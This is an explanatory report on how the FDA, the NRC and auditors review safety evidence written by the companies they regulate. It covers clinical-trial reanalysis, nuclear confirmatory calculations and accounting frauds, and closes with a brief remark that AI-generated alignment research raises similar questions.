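# How regulators review safety evidence produced by industry in drugs, nuclear power and finance, and what would carry over to AI-generated alignment research

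## Why do regulators rely on safety evidence written by the companies they regulate?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug runs the clinical trials itself or pays others to run them. A company that wants to operate a reactor writes the analysis meant to show that the reactor will be safe. The managers of a publicly traded company prepare the accounts that investors use to value it. An outside reviewer then decides whether to believe the company's evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews it for reactors. Private firms audit the accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms.

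A submission is the package of data, analysis and argument that a company hands over. Each field has its own name for the company. US drug regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, define a sponsor as the person who initiates and takes responsibility for a clinical investigation. This is usually the drug company that pays for the trial and later applies for approval. A licensee holds a licence to build or run a reactor. An issuer sells shares or bonds to the public and must hire an independent auditor.

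Regulators are small next to the industries they review. According to the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), a record of talks by FDA officials, the agency inspected about 350 of more than 30,000 clinical investigators a year in the late 1990s. These are the doctors who run a trial at a particular hospital or clinic. The FDA therefore got most of its information about most trial sites from the sponsor.

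### Reasons for the arrangement

In 1933, a Senate committee considered an alternative, a bill under which government accountants would audit companies that sold securities. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) uses the hearings to trace how the committee came to drop the idea. The main witness was Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. He told the senators that accountants who had worked for a company for twenty years could examine its books faster and more cheaply than the government, because they already knew the business and the weak points of its bookkeeping. Government auditors, he said, would have to deal with every kind of business at once. When a senator suggested hiring five or six hundred accountants, Carter doubted that they would leave private practice and added that Washington would need more buildings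 to house them.

Carter had an interest in the outcome, since his profession stood to get the work, and Wiesen has a low opinion of the committee's deliberations. The senators knew almost nothing about auditing. They had not worked out how government audits would run, and the registration fees they planned to use would have paid for only very limited audits. They gave little attention to whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays it.

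Still, the points about cost and expertise apply to drugs and reactors at least as well as to accounts. A regulator that ran its own trials would need hospitals, patients and a research budget comparable to the industry's. Regulators also have less access to information. The engineers who designed a plant know which assumptions went into it, and hospital staff see the patients. An outsider writing the evidence independently would first have to ask the company for most of it.

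The remaining reason is the burden of proof. American drug law before 1938 illustrates what can happen when the government carries it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require companies to send the government anything before they sold a drug. To get a drug off the market, officials had to show that its label was false and misleading, and the Supreme Court then ruled that the act did not cover false claims about effectiveness. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found in his favor.

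If the applicant carries the burden of proof instead, a product whose safety is in doubt stays off the market until the evidence is good enough. But a company that has to prove its drug is safe also has to produce the evidence. Carter made a version of this argument in 1933, when he objected that government review of accounts would put the burden on the Federal Trade Commission, which was then due to administer the law, rather than on the issuer.

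The drawback is that the company writing the evidence gains from a favourable result. A sponsor's revenue depends on approval and a licensee's on permission to run the plant, while managers' pay and reputation often depend on the profits they report. Even a company that forges nothing can choose what to mention. The FDA officials at the Institute of Medicine's workshop described six clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. Sponsors that found the problems left the bad data out of their submissions, but none reported the investigators to the FDA, and no regulation required them to.

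### The three systems

The FDA's strongest power comes before a drug goes on sale. It dates from 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze, had killed 107 people. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of that year made manufacturers show that a drug was safe and file an application before selling it, but approval was automatic if the FDA did not act within a set time. In 1962, Congress replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA specifically approve each drug before sale. By then thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused thousands of malformed births in Western Europe, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. The 1962 amendments also made companies provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked. Companies remained responsible for the studies.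 The FDA reviews the results of laboratory, animal and human tests but does not develop or test products itself, with a partial exception for biological products such as vaccines, many of which it tests lot by lot to check manufacturing quality.

Nuclear regulation began inside an agency that was also supposed to help the industry grow. NRC's *Our History* traces this to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made commercial nuclear power possible and told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage it and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the commission's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant locations were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. A separate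 research and development agency, later part of the Department of Energy, started work the same day (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

The applicant bears the burden of proof in NRC licensing proceedings unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*. Because a reactor runs for decades and its parts age, the NRC supervises the plant for as long as it operates, and it relies on the licensee for much of the information. A director or responsible officer who learns of a violation, or of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, must notify the NRC. Knowingly failing to do so brings a civil penalty, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*.

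A company's managers prepare its accounts, and a private auditing firm examines them and gives an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 to regulate the securities markets, held in an early case about Interstate Hosiery Mills that managers carry the primary responsibility for the accounts. Hiring an auditor, however reputable, was a check on management's accounting and no substitute for it. When Senator Barkley asked Carter in 1933 who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The second layer of checking, in which someone else reviews the auditors' work, was missing for most of the twentieth century.

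The accounting profession more or less regulated itself for almost seventy years. In 1938, a fraud was discovered at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose accounts had passed its audits. According to SEC Historical Society's *The Accounting Profession*, the SEC's investigation was the most searching that any government body had yet made of an independent audit, and its report of December 1940 dealt with the practices of the whole profession. The profession still went on regulating itself. SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* lists a series of failures from Westec, a Houston oil and mining company that collapsed in 1965, to Enron, WorldCom and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the early 2000s. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the PCAOB to oversee and inspect the firms that audit public companies.

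The same 2002 act weakened managers' hold over the auditor by changing who picks it. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, explains in *Our History* that a committee of the company's board, independent of management, now hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. But the company is still the client and the source of the money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that auditors in this position are dependent and that the government should stop calling them independent.

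### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can ask whether a submission's records are true, whether the analysis of them is right, and whether the conclusion follows from the analysis. A submission can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two, and methods that catch one kind of failure are often useless against another.

McKesson & Robbins kept records that added up but were false. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) set out the undisputed facts in a confidential letter to its members. At the end of 1937, the company's balance sheet overstated its assets by about $19 million, because roughly $10 million of stock and $9 million of customers' debts did not exist. The president and a few accomplices had allegedly invented a foreign trade in crude drugs, using a dummy sales agency, a dummy Canadian financial house and five dummy Canadian suppliers. The auditors charged 21,000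 hours to the 1937 audit. They checked the stock sheets for clerical accuracy, compared prices with purchase invoices and trade journals, and received letters, mailed directly to their offices, in which the suppliers confirmed how much stock they held. All of this evidence agreed because the invoices and letters were also forged.

The auditors did not write to the customers who supposedly owed the money. The president had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent. More hours of the same work would probably not have exposed the fraud. The auditors needed to check something the conspirators did not control, such as a warehouse or a real customer. Even a letter from outside was weak evidence unless they could confirm that its sender existed. SEC counsel asked witnesses at the hearings whether auditors should establish for themselves that a client's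 trading partners were real.

The usual term for what was missing is data integrity, which means that records are complete, accurate and traceable to what someone observed or calculated. FDA reviewers check it partly at their desks, by comparing hospitals with one another and tables with the listings behind them. Institute of Medicine speakers said that clinical and statistical reviewers often spend half or more of their time on the validity of data, in a broad sense. Reviewers can find inconsistencies this way, but not a forgery that is consistent throughout. To detect one, an inspector has to visit the hospital or clinic and compare the submission with the original records, which is a large part of why records are expensive to check.

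A company can analyse accurate records wrongly. A statistician may leave out patients who should count, or an engineer may use a model that underestimates how hot a reactor core will get. Fact and judgement are especially hard to separate in accounting. George O. May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, pointed out in 1933 that "Land, buildings, plant and machinery, at cost", with a figure beside it, looks like a plain statement of fact, although what to regard as cost is often a difficult matter of opinion. Reviewers can check an analysis more easily than the records, because a competent outsider who has the data can redo the analysis. When one hospital's data prove unreliable, for instance, the FDA asks whether the trial's overall result still holds without them. But redoing an analysis doesn't test the records behind it, and repeating the sums at McKesson & Robbins would have given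 the same totals from its false records.

Even when the measurements are accurate and the statistics correct, a company's conclusion may not follow from them. Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal route, accelerated approval, for drugs against serious diseases that show an encouraging effect such as shrinking tumours. It can still be unknown whether patients live longer, so the FDA makes the approval conditional on the company verifying the benefit afterwards. Trial design can also make a conclusion unreliable. Jay Siegel, an FDA official, told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent are far more likely than others to falsely find that a drug works. Careless conduct tends to blur any difference between the groups, and in these trials the sponsor hopes to find no difference.

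In nuclear power, the gap often comes from what the analysis left out. An analysis can be right about every accident it covers without showing that the plant is safe, because it may leave others out. In March 1979, about half of the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island melted in an accident that started with small equipment failures. The NRC then put much greater emphasis on severe accidents that start this way and on operator training.

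Reviewers differ in how far they will challenge a company's conclusions. In 1933, nine leading accounting firms told the New York Stock Exchange that the judgements in a set of accounts were primarily management's to make. They said an auditor should dissent from judgements that were "manifestly unsound" but should not overrule reasonable ones over minor differences. The FDA does not have to defer to a drug's sponsor in this way, because it can decline to approve the drug.

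Companies that develop AI models now produce much of the evidence that those models are safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed an approval process for the most capable models, modelled on the FDA's, with the burden of proof on developers. It also warned that regulators come to depend on industry where benchmarks do not yet exist and companies hold the knowledge. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of these companies' research, including some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A reviewer of that work has to consider that the company gains from a favourable result, and that the reliability of the AI that produced the work is part of what is in question.

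## What does the FDA do with a company's clinical-trial data?

The FDA starts reviewing a clinical trial before the trial begins. A new drug first goes through small trials, known as phases 1 and 2, which give an early idea of its safety, dose and effect. Larger phase 3 trials then supply most of the evidence for approval, and the decisive ones are called pivotal trials. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) advises companies to discuss with the agency how they plan to prove that a drug works. They should do this early on, and no later than the meeting at the end of phase 2. If FDA staff think that the comparison drug is out of date, or that the main measurement has little to do with how patients fare, they can object while the company can still fix the problem by rewriting its plan instead of running another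 trial. The meeting doesn't commit the FDA to approving the drug. FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough once they have the full application.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The protocol is the trial's written plan. It covers who may enrol, what each group receives, and what the doctors measure and when. The trial's success usually depends on one measurement, the primary endpoint, such as survival time or the rate of heart attacks and strokes. A statistical analysis plan sets out the calculation. The FDA wants sponsors to specify the main analysis in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results, and to plan extra analyses that test the assumptions behind the main one, including those about patients whose data are missing.

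Most plans define success as a result that is statistically significant at the one-sided 0.025 level. A drug that does nothing will meet that standard by luck about 2.5% of the time, but only if the sponsor chose the analysis before seeing the results. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the sponsor can pick the best one afterward, the chance that at least one meets the standard is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers that chance, but the sponsor can also choose which patients to exclude, when to stop counting and how to treat dropouts. A reviewer could find each choice reasonable without knowing that the sponsor had picked the best of forty analyses. A dated plan lets the reviewer check which analysis the sponsor committed to.

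A trial may legitimately have more than one chance to succeed, for instance because it tests two doses. The plan then has to allow for this, most simply by halving the significance level for each dose to 1.25%. A Bayesian analysis combines the trial's results with a prior distribution, which describes how large the effect was likely to be before the trial began. A sponsor that could write the prior after the trial could choose one that favored its product, so the FDA wants to agree on the prior and the criteria for success at the design stage.

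Prespecification doesn't fix a bad design, though. A sponsor can commit in advance to a weak comparison treatment and then follow its plan exactly. The FDA gives the example of a placebo-controlled trial whose primary endpoint is how far patients can walk in six minutes, and in which the drug's effects reveal who is taking it. Patients who know they are on the drug may try harder, and staff who know may encourage them more. The planned analysis will count the extra metres as a benefit of the drug. In a very large trial, a difference too small to matter to patients can also be statistically significant, so the FDA separately requires that the effect be clinically meaningful.

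### The application and its reviewers

After the trials, the sponsor files its application, and FDA staff first check that it is complete enough to review. The FDA's drug centre published its checklist for this check in October 2025, according to *Policy and promises* (2026), an account of the agency's year by the regulatory analysis firm AgencyIQ. Along with written reports, the FDA requires data on each patient in standard electronic formats. One format, the Study Data Tabulation Model, holds what the hospitals and clinics collected, such as laboratory results and visits. The other, the Analysis Data Model, holds the variables that the sponsor's statisticians derived from those entries, such as the number of days from entering the trial to death. The agency also asks for the programs behind the main analyses. With the data and programs, a reviewer can trace a figure in the report back through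 each step to the entries for particular patients.

A medical reviewer, normally a physician, considers whether the benefit matters to patients and outweighs the harms. A statistical reviewer considers whether the trial's design and analysis support the claimed effect. They write separate reviews and can disagree, as they did over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Other specialists cover manufacturing, animal studies and how the body handles the drug.

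Jay Siegel described the medical side of this work to the Institute of Medicine's 1999 workshop. Reviewers checked whether the trial had followed its protocol, whether the data were consistent, and whether the investigators' clinical judgements were sound. They also worked with field inspectors to choose sites and records for closer examination. Classifying a cause of death or an adverse reaction often takes judgement, so reviewers might recheck these patient by patient. They paid more attention to pivotal trials, to trials in which patients or doctors knew who was getting the drug, and to sponsors whose earlier submissions had caused problems. Because of checks like these, data validity often took up half or more of reviewers' time in the 1990s, though standard electronic data have probably made some of the checks much faster since. Siegel also said that practice varied a good deal within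 the agency and that deadlines and workloads affected how much auditing got done.

During the review, FDA staff send the sponsor questions. They may ask why a patient is missing from an analysis, or request a table that the report lacks. Because they have the data, they can check the sponsor's answers themselves.

### Reanalysis

Reanalysis starts with the sponsor's main result. A statistician rebuilds the analysis datasets from the tabulations, runs the planned calculation and compares the result with the study report. A mismatch may come from a programming error or from a decision that isn't in the plan, such as leaving out patients who took too few doses.

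Missing data are often the harder problem, because no calculation can recover what happened to a patient who left. Suppose a trial has 400 patients in each group. On the drug, 340 finish and 204 of them improve. On placebo, 380 finish and 190 improve. Among those who finished, the improvement rate is 60% on the drug and 50% on placebo, a difference that easily meets the 0.025 threshold. But 60 patients left the drug group and only 20 left the placebo group, perhaps because of side effects. If the reviewer counts everyone who left as a failure, the rates become 51% and 47.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewers therefore rerun the analysis under several plausible assumptions to see when the result no longer holds. FDA guidance lists extensive dropout among the faults that can stop even a randomised, double-blind trial from counting as adequate and well controlled.

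Reviewers also break the result down by age, sex, disease stage, earlier treatment and region. A trial cut into enough subgroups will show no benefit in some of them by chance, so reviewers have to be careful with these figures. An effect that comes almost entirely from one country or one hospital is more worrying. Recalculating without a bad site's patients is enough only if the errors are confined to that site. Murray Lumpkin, another FDA official at the Institute of Medicine's workshop, said that if the investigator couldn't reasonably explain the errors, staff looked for the same pattern at other sites, and that finding it could cast doubt on the whole study.

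The FDA ends a review with an approval or a complete response letter, which gives its specific reasons for not approving the application in its present form. Some letters call for another trial, and others concern only a fault at a factory. The sponsor can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. Until 2025 the FDA kept most of these letters confidential, so investors and doctors usually had only the company's account of why the FDA had turned down its drug. The agency released two large batches that year. AgencyIQ reports that the FDA has since released redacted letters almost as fast as it sends them.

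### Reviewing without the patient-level data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has instead relied mainly on the company's clinical summaries and study reports. These come in a format that doesn't allow further analysis, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. An assessor can look for contradictions in them and ask for another calculation, but the company does that calculation and learns exactly what the assessor is worried about.

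European law already lets regulators request the underlying data, and in September 2022 the EMA began a pilot to find out what they would gain by using it. The EMA planned to include about ten applications over two to three years, according to its *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025). Officials hoped to send companies fewer questions and make better use of inspections. An interim review in October 2024 found that the data had improved regulators' decisions, and Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews* reports that the pilot will continue until further notice. The review drew on a survey of participants, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of decisions made with and without the data. Under the European Commission's proposed reform of EU medicines law, companies would routinely submit clinical study data with their first application for a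 medicine, according to the EMA.

In December 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop requiring patient-level data in analyses of real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as medical records and insurance claims. The document behind the announcement covered medical devices, for which AgencyIQ says this was already the policy. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, indicated that the change would extend to drugs, but by April 2026 the agency had given drug companies no details.

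### One pivotal trial or two

Congress wrote "investigations", in the plural, into the 1962 amendments, and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two trials. A useless drug passes one trial by chance 1 time in 40, but passes two independent trials only 1 time in 1,600 (40 × 40).

How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs that reach pivotal trials are useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, 90 working drugs pass along with about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If it requires two, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless drug does. The second trial screens out nearly all the useless drugs that passed the first, but it also rejects nine working ones. If half of the candidates work, useless drugs make up less than 3%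 of those that pass a single trial, so a second trial has much less to correct.

In February 2026, the FDA's leaders, including Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one pivotal trial would be enough by default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accepted that requiring two trials lowers the false-positive rate from 250 to 6 in 10,000. They argued that the two-trial rule made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked, but that companies now understand a drug's mechanism far better before a large trial begins. They wrote that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. They also pointed out that two trials with the same poor comparison group can both give misleading results. Under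 the new default, a company would still need confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism or results from a related disease.

Prasad and Makary's main example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates, but a drug that effective would pass almost any test. A second trial is most useful for a drug with a modest effect, where luck or a small bias could explain the whole result. Prasad and Makary kept the option of requiring more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, when its endpoint is short-term or a surrogate for what patients feel, or when the trial has some weakness.

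The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. Prasad and Makary had anticipated this point, writing that defaults influence what people do and that companies had been unsure when the FDA would accept a single trial.

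Many of the objections were about how the FDA had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and why a two-page opinion article had come out without a guidance document (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer drug reviews for years, cited the policy and how it became public as one of his reasons for leaving. Others objected to the policy itself. Patricia Zettler, an FDA law specialist, told STAT, a health news outlet, that the agency already faced criticism for accepting single trials too often and setting the bar too low. Legal experts were also unsure whether the FDA could set aside the two-trial standard altogether.

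Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was more sympathetic. He told Al-Faruque that the article's other factors were reasonable, although he wanted far more detail. He had worked on very large heart trials, each of which essentially met the statistical standard of two trials. A single large trial deals well with the problem of luck, because the sponsor can commit to a significance level of 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 40.

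However, a stricter level does not protect against bias. If patients can guess their treatment, or the endpoint favours the drug for an unnoticed reason, a larger trial will only measure the wrong answer more precisely. The FDA makes this point in its guidance. Even two identical trials can share a flaw, so two trials of different design may be more convincing, such as one in diabetics who rely on diet and exercise and another in diabetics already taking several drugs. A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives an example in which any trial has a 4% chance of a supply or conduct failure that seriously compromises its data. With two independent trials, the chance of having no sound data is 0.16%, compared with 4% for a single trial.

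The revised draft guidance, issued on June 24, 2026, is more cautious than the announcement and doesn't call one trial the default. The FDA generally expects a sponsor with a single trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from other controlled trials of the same drug or closely related drugs, or a trial that is highly persuasive by itself. To judge whether a trial is persuasive by itself, the agency looks for a broad group of patients, an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, little missing data and consistent results across subgroups. It also warns that the usual significance threshold of 0.025 may be too lenient for a lone trial when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. Its review divisions can still recommend a second trial.

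Comments on the draft closed on September 22, 2026, and it was still a draft in early December. Makary and Prasad have left the FDA, and the law hasn't changed. European regulators remain stricter. The EMA has accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are "exceptionally compelling". Clinical Supply Leader reports that in September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". But nearly half of recent EU approvals rested on one pivotal trial, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Many of these approvals were for rare diseases, cancer or immune disorders. Outside those areas, 80 of 101 approved uses had two or more pivotal trials.

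### Problems that a dataset doesn't reveal

A reanalysis can confirm a company's calculations even if the underlying records are false, as the audit at McKesson & Robbins did. If a clinic invents a patient and gives him believable test results, his row in the database looks like any other. So does the row of a real patient if someone changed his blood pressure reading on the chart before a clerk typed it in. Comparing sites exposes only careless forgery, where the invented patients are too similar to each other.

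Blinding limits some of the damage from fabricated data. A doctor who doesn't know which patients are on the drug can't easily invent results that favour it, and made-up patients will tend to make the groups look more alike. That helps the sponsor in an equivalence trial, which tries to show that two treatments work about equally well. Blinding also doesn't help if someone at the company alters records after learning which patients took the drug.

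A second trial isn't always a check on this either, because the same people may work on both. FDA officials told the Institute of Medicine about six investigators who had committed serious misconduct. At least 13 sponsors had used two or more of them, and one sponsor had used all six. The officials also described what inspectors found at the worst of the trial sites for drugs approved in 1997. One investigator had enrolled a quarter of his subjects at undocumented sites and kept no original data at his main site. At another site, some treatment records were dated before the person concerned had started working there. Neither problem would necessarily show up in the data a sponsor submits.

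## What does a regulator gain by running its own calculations?

When the FDA reanalyses a trial, it starts from records of real patients. No such records exist for the worst accidents at a particular reactor, because nobody would deliberately break a main coolant pipe at a working plant to collect data. The licensee has to calculate what would happen. NRC staff can review that calculation. They can also do what the NRC calls confirmatory analysis, which means modelling the same accident with the agency's own computer codes and comparing the results.

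### The loss-of-coolant accident

Most American reactors are pressurised-water reactors, in which water at about 2,250 pounds per square inch carries heat away from the core. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops sharply and much of the water escapes, some of it as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power. The cladding gets hotter until the emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks and pumps, refills the reactor vessel.

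Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam, giving off heat and hydrogen, and the reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter. It also makes the cladding brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them, and water does not flow easily through a heap of broken fuel.

eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives the text of the federal rule, 10 CFR 50.46, which sets five limits. The calculated peak cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the system must go on removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

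*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) describes the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for whether the core keeps a coolable shape. Much like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, they are measured in place of the outcome that matters and do not guarantee it. The nuclear industry wants to use more highly enriched fuel and leave it in the reactor longer. Fuel pellets left in that long can break into fragments, which may escape through burst cladding. A plant could then meet the temperature limit without assurance that its core would keep a coolable shape.

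The rule calls the licensee's whole method of calculation an evaluation model, which includes the computer programs, their assumptions, the input values and the procedure for using them. The licensee has to run it for enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and locations, to be sure of including the worst. The largest is a complete break of the biggest coolant pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

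A licensee can choose between two kinds of model. The older kind follows Appendix K of the regulations, which requires pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than a 1971 industry standard predicted. A reviewer can fairly easily check that a model includes these assumptions. But the results don't show how much margin the plant really has, and an assumption that is pessimistic for one accident may be optimistic for another.

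Since 1988 licensees have also been able to use a realistic model. They must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the plant will stay within the limits. Engineers commonly take this to mean 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes fall below the calculated upper value. One way to get that value is to run the code 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. However, the runs cover only the uncertainties the engineers thought of, over the ranges they chose. A regulator reviewing a realistic model therefore has to judge those choices, which is harder than checking that a prescribed assumption was used.

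### How the NRC reviews the calculation

Companies that design reactors or fuel usually submit a method once, in a topical report, so that many plants can use it. NRC engineers examine the equations, the comparisons with experiments and the treatment of uncertainty. If they approve the method, they attach conditions, such as the fuel types and power range for which it is valid. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, submitted its loss-of-coolant method this way. The staff's draft review of the third revision, *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, marks the company's proprietary information for withholding, so outsiders can't follow all of the reasoning.

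The staff then review how a licensee applied the method to its own plant. They check that the plant meets the conditions of the method's approval, that the inputs describe the plant as built, and that the licensee has found the worst break. Those conditions have no effect if the licensee ignores them and the NRC doesn't notice, as happened at the Maine Yankee reactor.

NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes confirmatory analysis as one of the tools that staff may use in a safety review, and explains what its computer codes do. FAST calculates the temperature and pressure inside a fuel rod, and PARCS calculates how much power each part of the core produces. TRACE uses both results to calculate how water and steam move through the reactor and how hot the cladding gets, which staff can compare with the 2,200 °F limit. MELCOR covers severe accidents, in which the core melts,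 and estimates how much radioactive material escapes.

The licensee's duties continue after approval. If it changes the model or finds an error that affects the calculated temperature, it must report this to the NRC at least once a year, or within 30 days if the effect is more than 50 °F. The sizes of the effects are added regardless of direction, so an error that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 25 °F count as 55 °F, although the result has moved by only 5 °F. This rule is sensible because a model with two large errors is less trustworthy than one with a single small error, even if the final temperatures match.

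### Testing the regulator's codes

The NRC also needs evidence that its own codes are accurate. *Code Qualification for Traditional LWR Fuel*, by Geelhood, Bales and Porter, describes how researchers at the NRC and a national laboratory test FAST. Some experiments isolate a single process, such as how fast cladding stretches under pressure or how much a pellet swells. Others measure the combined result in a whole rod, including the temperature at the centre of the fuel, for which the researchers have a large set of measurements from the Halden test reactor in Norway. Nobody can measure the stress in the cladding directly, so the researchers compare the calculated gas pressure inside the rod with measurements and work out the stress from the pressure using a standard engineering code.

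A computer code that predicts one accident well may not predict another. *Applicability of TRACE/PARCS to MELLLA+ BWR ATWS Analyses* (Yarsky, 2011) assesses whether the codes TRACE and PARCS can simulate a boiling-water reactor running at 120% of its original power when its control rods fail to shut it down. Yarsky listed the physical processes that matter most in that accident, checked that the codes modeled each one, and compared their results with experiments. Agreement was minimal or insufficient in some comparisons, including some on how hot fuel dries out and gets wet again. After reviewing these cases, he judged the codes adequate for every process he had ranked as highly important.

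Four outside experts reviewed TRACE itself in 2007 and 2008, with 200 hours each. They had the code and some sample problems but did not have to run it. According to the transcript of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Meeting of the Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2008), they judged it a good code "within the assessment range", meaning for conditions like those in the experiments used to test it. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee and a former chairman of it, suggested that a coefficient labelled "friction" might be making up for some other fault in the code, and that nobody would mind as long as the results fitted the data. That may be good enough inside the tested range, but the two faults may no longer cancel outside it.

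### What the gap shows

Suppose that a licensee and the NRC calculate the peak cladding temperature for the same break. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Licensee's code | NRC's code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,760 °F | 1,850 °F | 90 °F |
| NRC repeats its run with the licensee's starting fuel temperature | 1,760 °F | 1,780 °F | 20 °F |
| Emergency pumps start ten seconds late | 1,800 °F | 1,960 °F | 160 °F |

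The licensee adds 250 °F to its base case for uncertainty, giving an upper value of 2,010 °F, which is 190 °F below the limit. The same allowance raises the NRC's figure to 2,100 °F, though this comparison is rough because the two codes may not have the same uncertainty. The plant passes on either calculation, so the reviewer might reasonably decide not to investigate the 90 °F gap. But if the allowance were 400 °F, the licensee's upper value would be 2,160 °F and the NRC's 2,250 °F. The plant would then pass only on the licensee's calculation, and the reviewer would have to find out where the gap comes from.

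In the second row, the NRC uses the licensee's figure for the temperature of the fuel before the accident, and 70 of the 90 degrees of difference disappear. The reviewer can then ask what measurements show that this fuel runs as cool as the licensee assumes. If the measurements are good, the NRC has to change its own input.

The third row is a sensitivity run, in which the reviewer changes one input to see how much it matters. A ten-second delay adds 40 °F in the licensee's calculation and 110 °F in the NRC's. One possible reason is that the NRC's cladding is already hotter, so the reaction with steam heats it faster. With the 250 °F allowance, the NRC's result is 2,210 °F, just over the limit, while the licensee's is still 150 °F below it. The reviewer has learned that the plant's safety may depend on how quickly the pumps start, and can ask for test records or a stricter limit on the starting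 time. A paper review could have missed this, because the licensee's sensitivity run showed only a small effect from the delay.

A close match in peak temperature is limited evidence that the two codes agree about the accident, because differences between them can cancel out. One code could start with hotter fuel but refill the core faster, and so reach the same peak as the other. Reviewers therefore also compare pressures, water levels and timing over the whole accident.

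A gap between a regulator's result and a company's doesn't show which one is wrong. NRC's *Computer Codes* describes a comparison between VARSKIN 3, an NRC-sponsored code for radiation doses to the skin, and a more general code from Los Alamos National Laboratory. VARSKIN increasingly overestimated the dose as the energy of the radiation rose, so the NRC paid to replace the faulty part.

### Reviews where it made a difference

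The NRC uses risk models of American plants to estimate how likely an equipment failure is to lead to core damage. Each model needs success criteria, such as how many pumps must work and how quickly operators must act. Dennis and Campbell explain in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the agency had taken most of these criteria from the industry's own models. As a result, some plants that should have behaved alike in an accident had different criteria. NRC researchers ran new calculations for one common type of boiling-water reactor and used them to update the criteria. The agency would not have found the inconsistencies by checking each plant's arithmetic.

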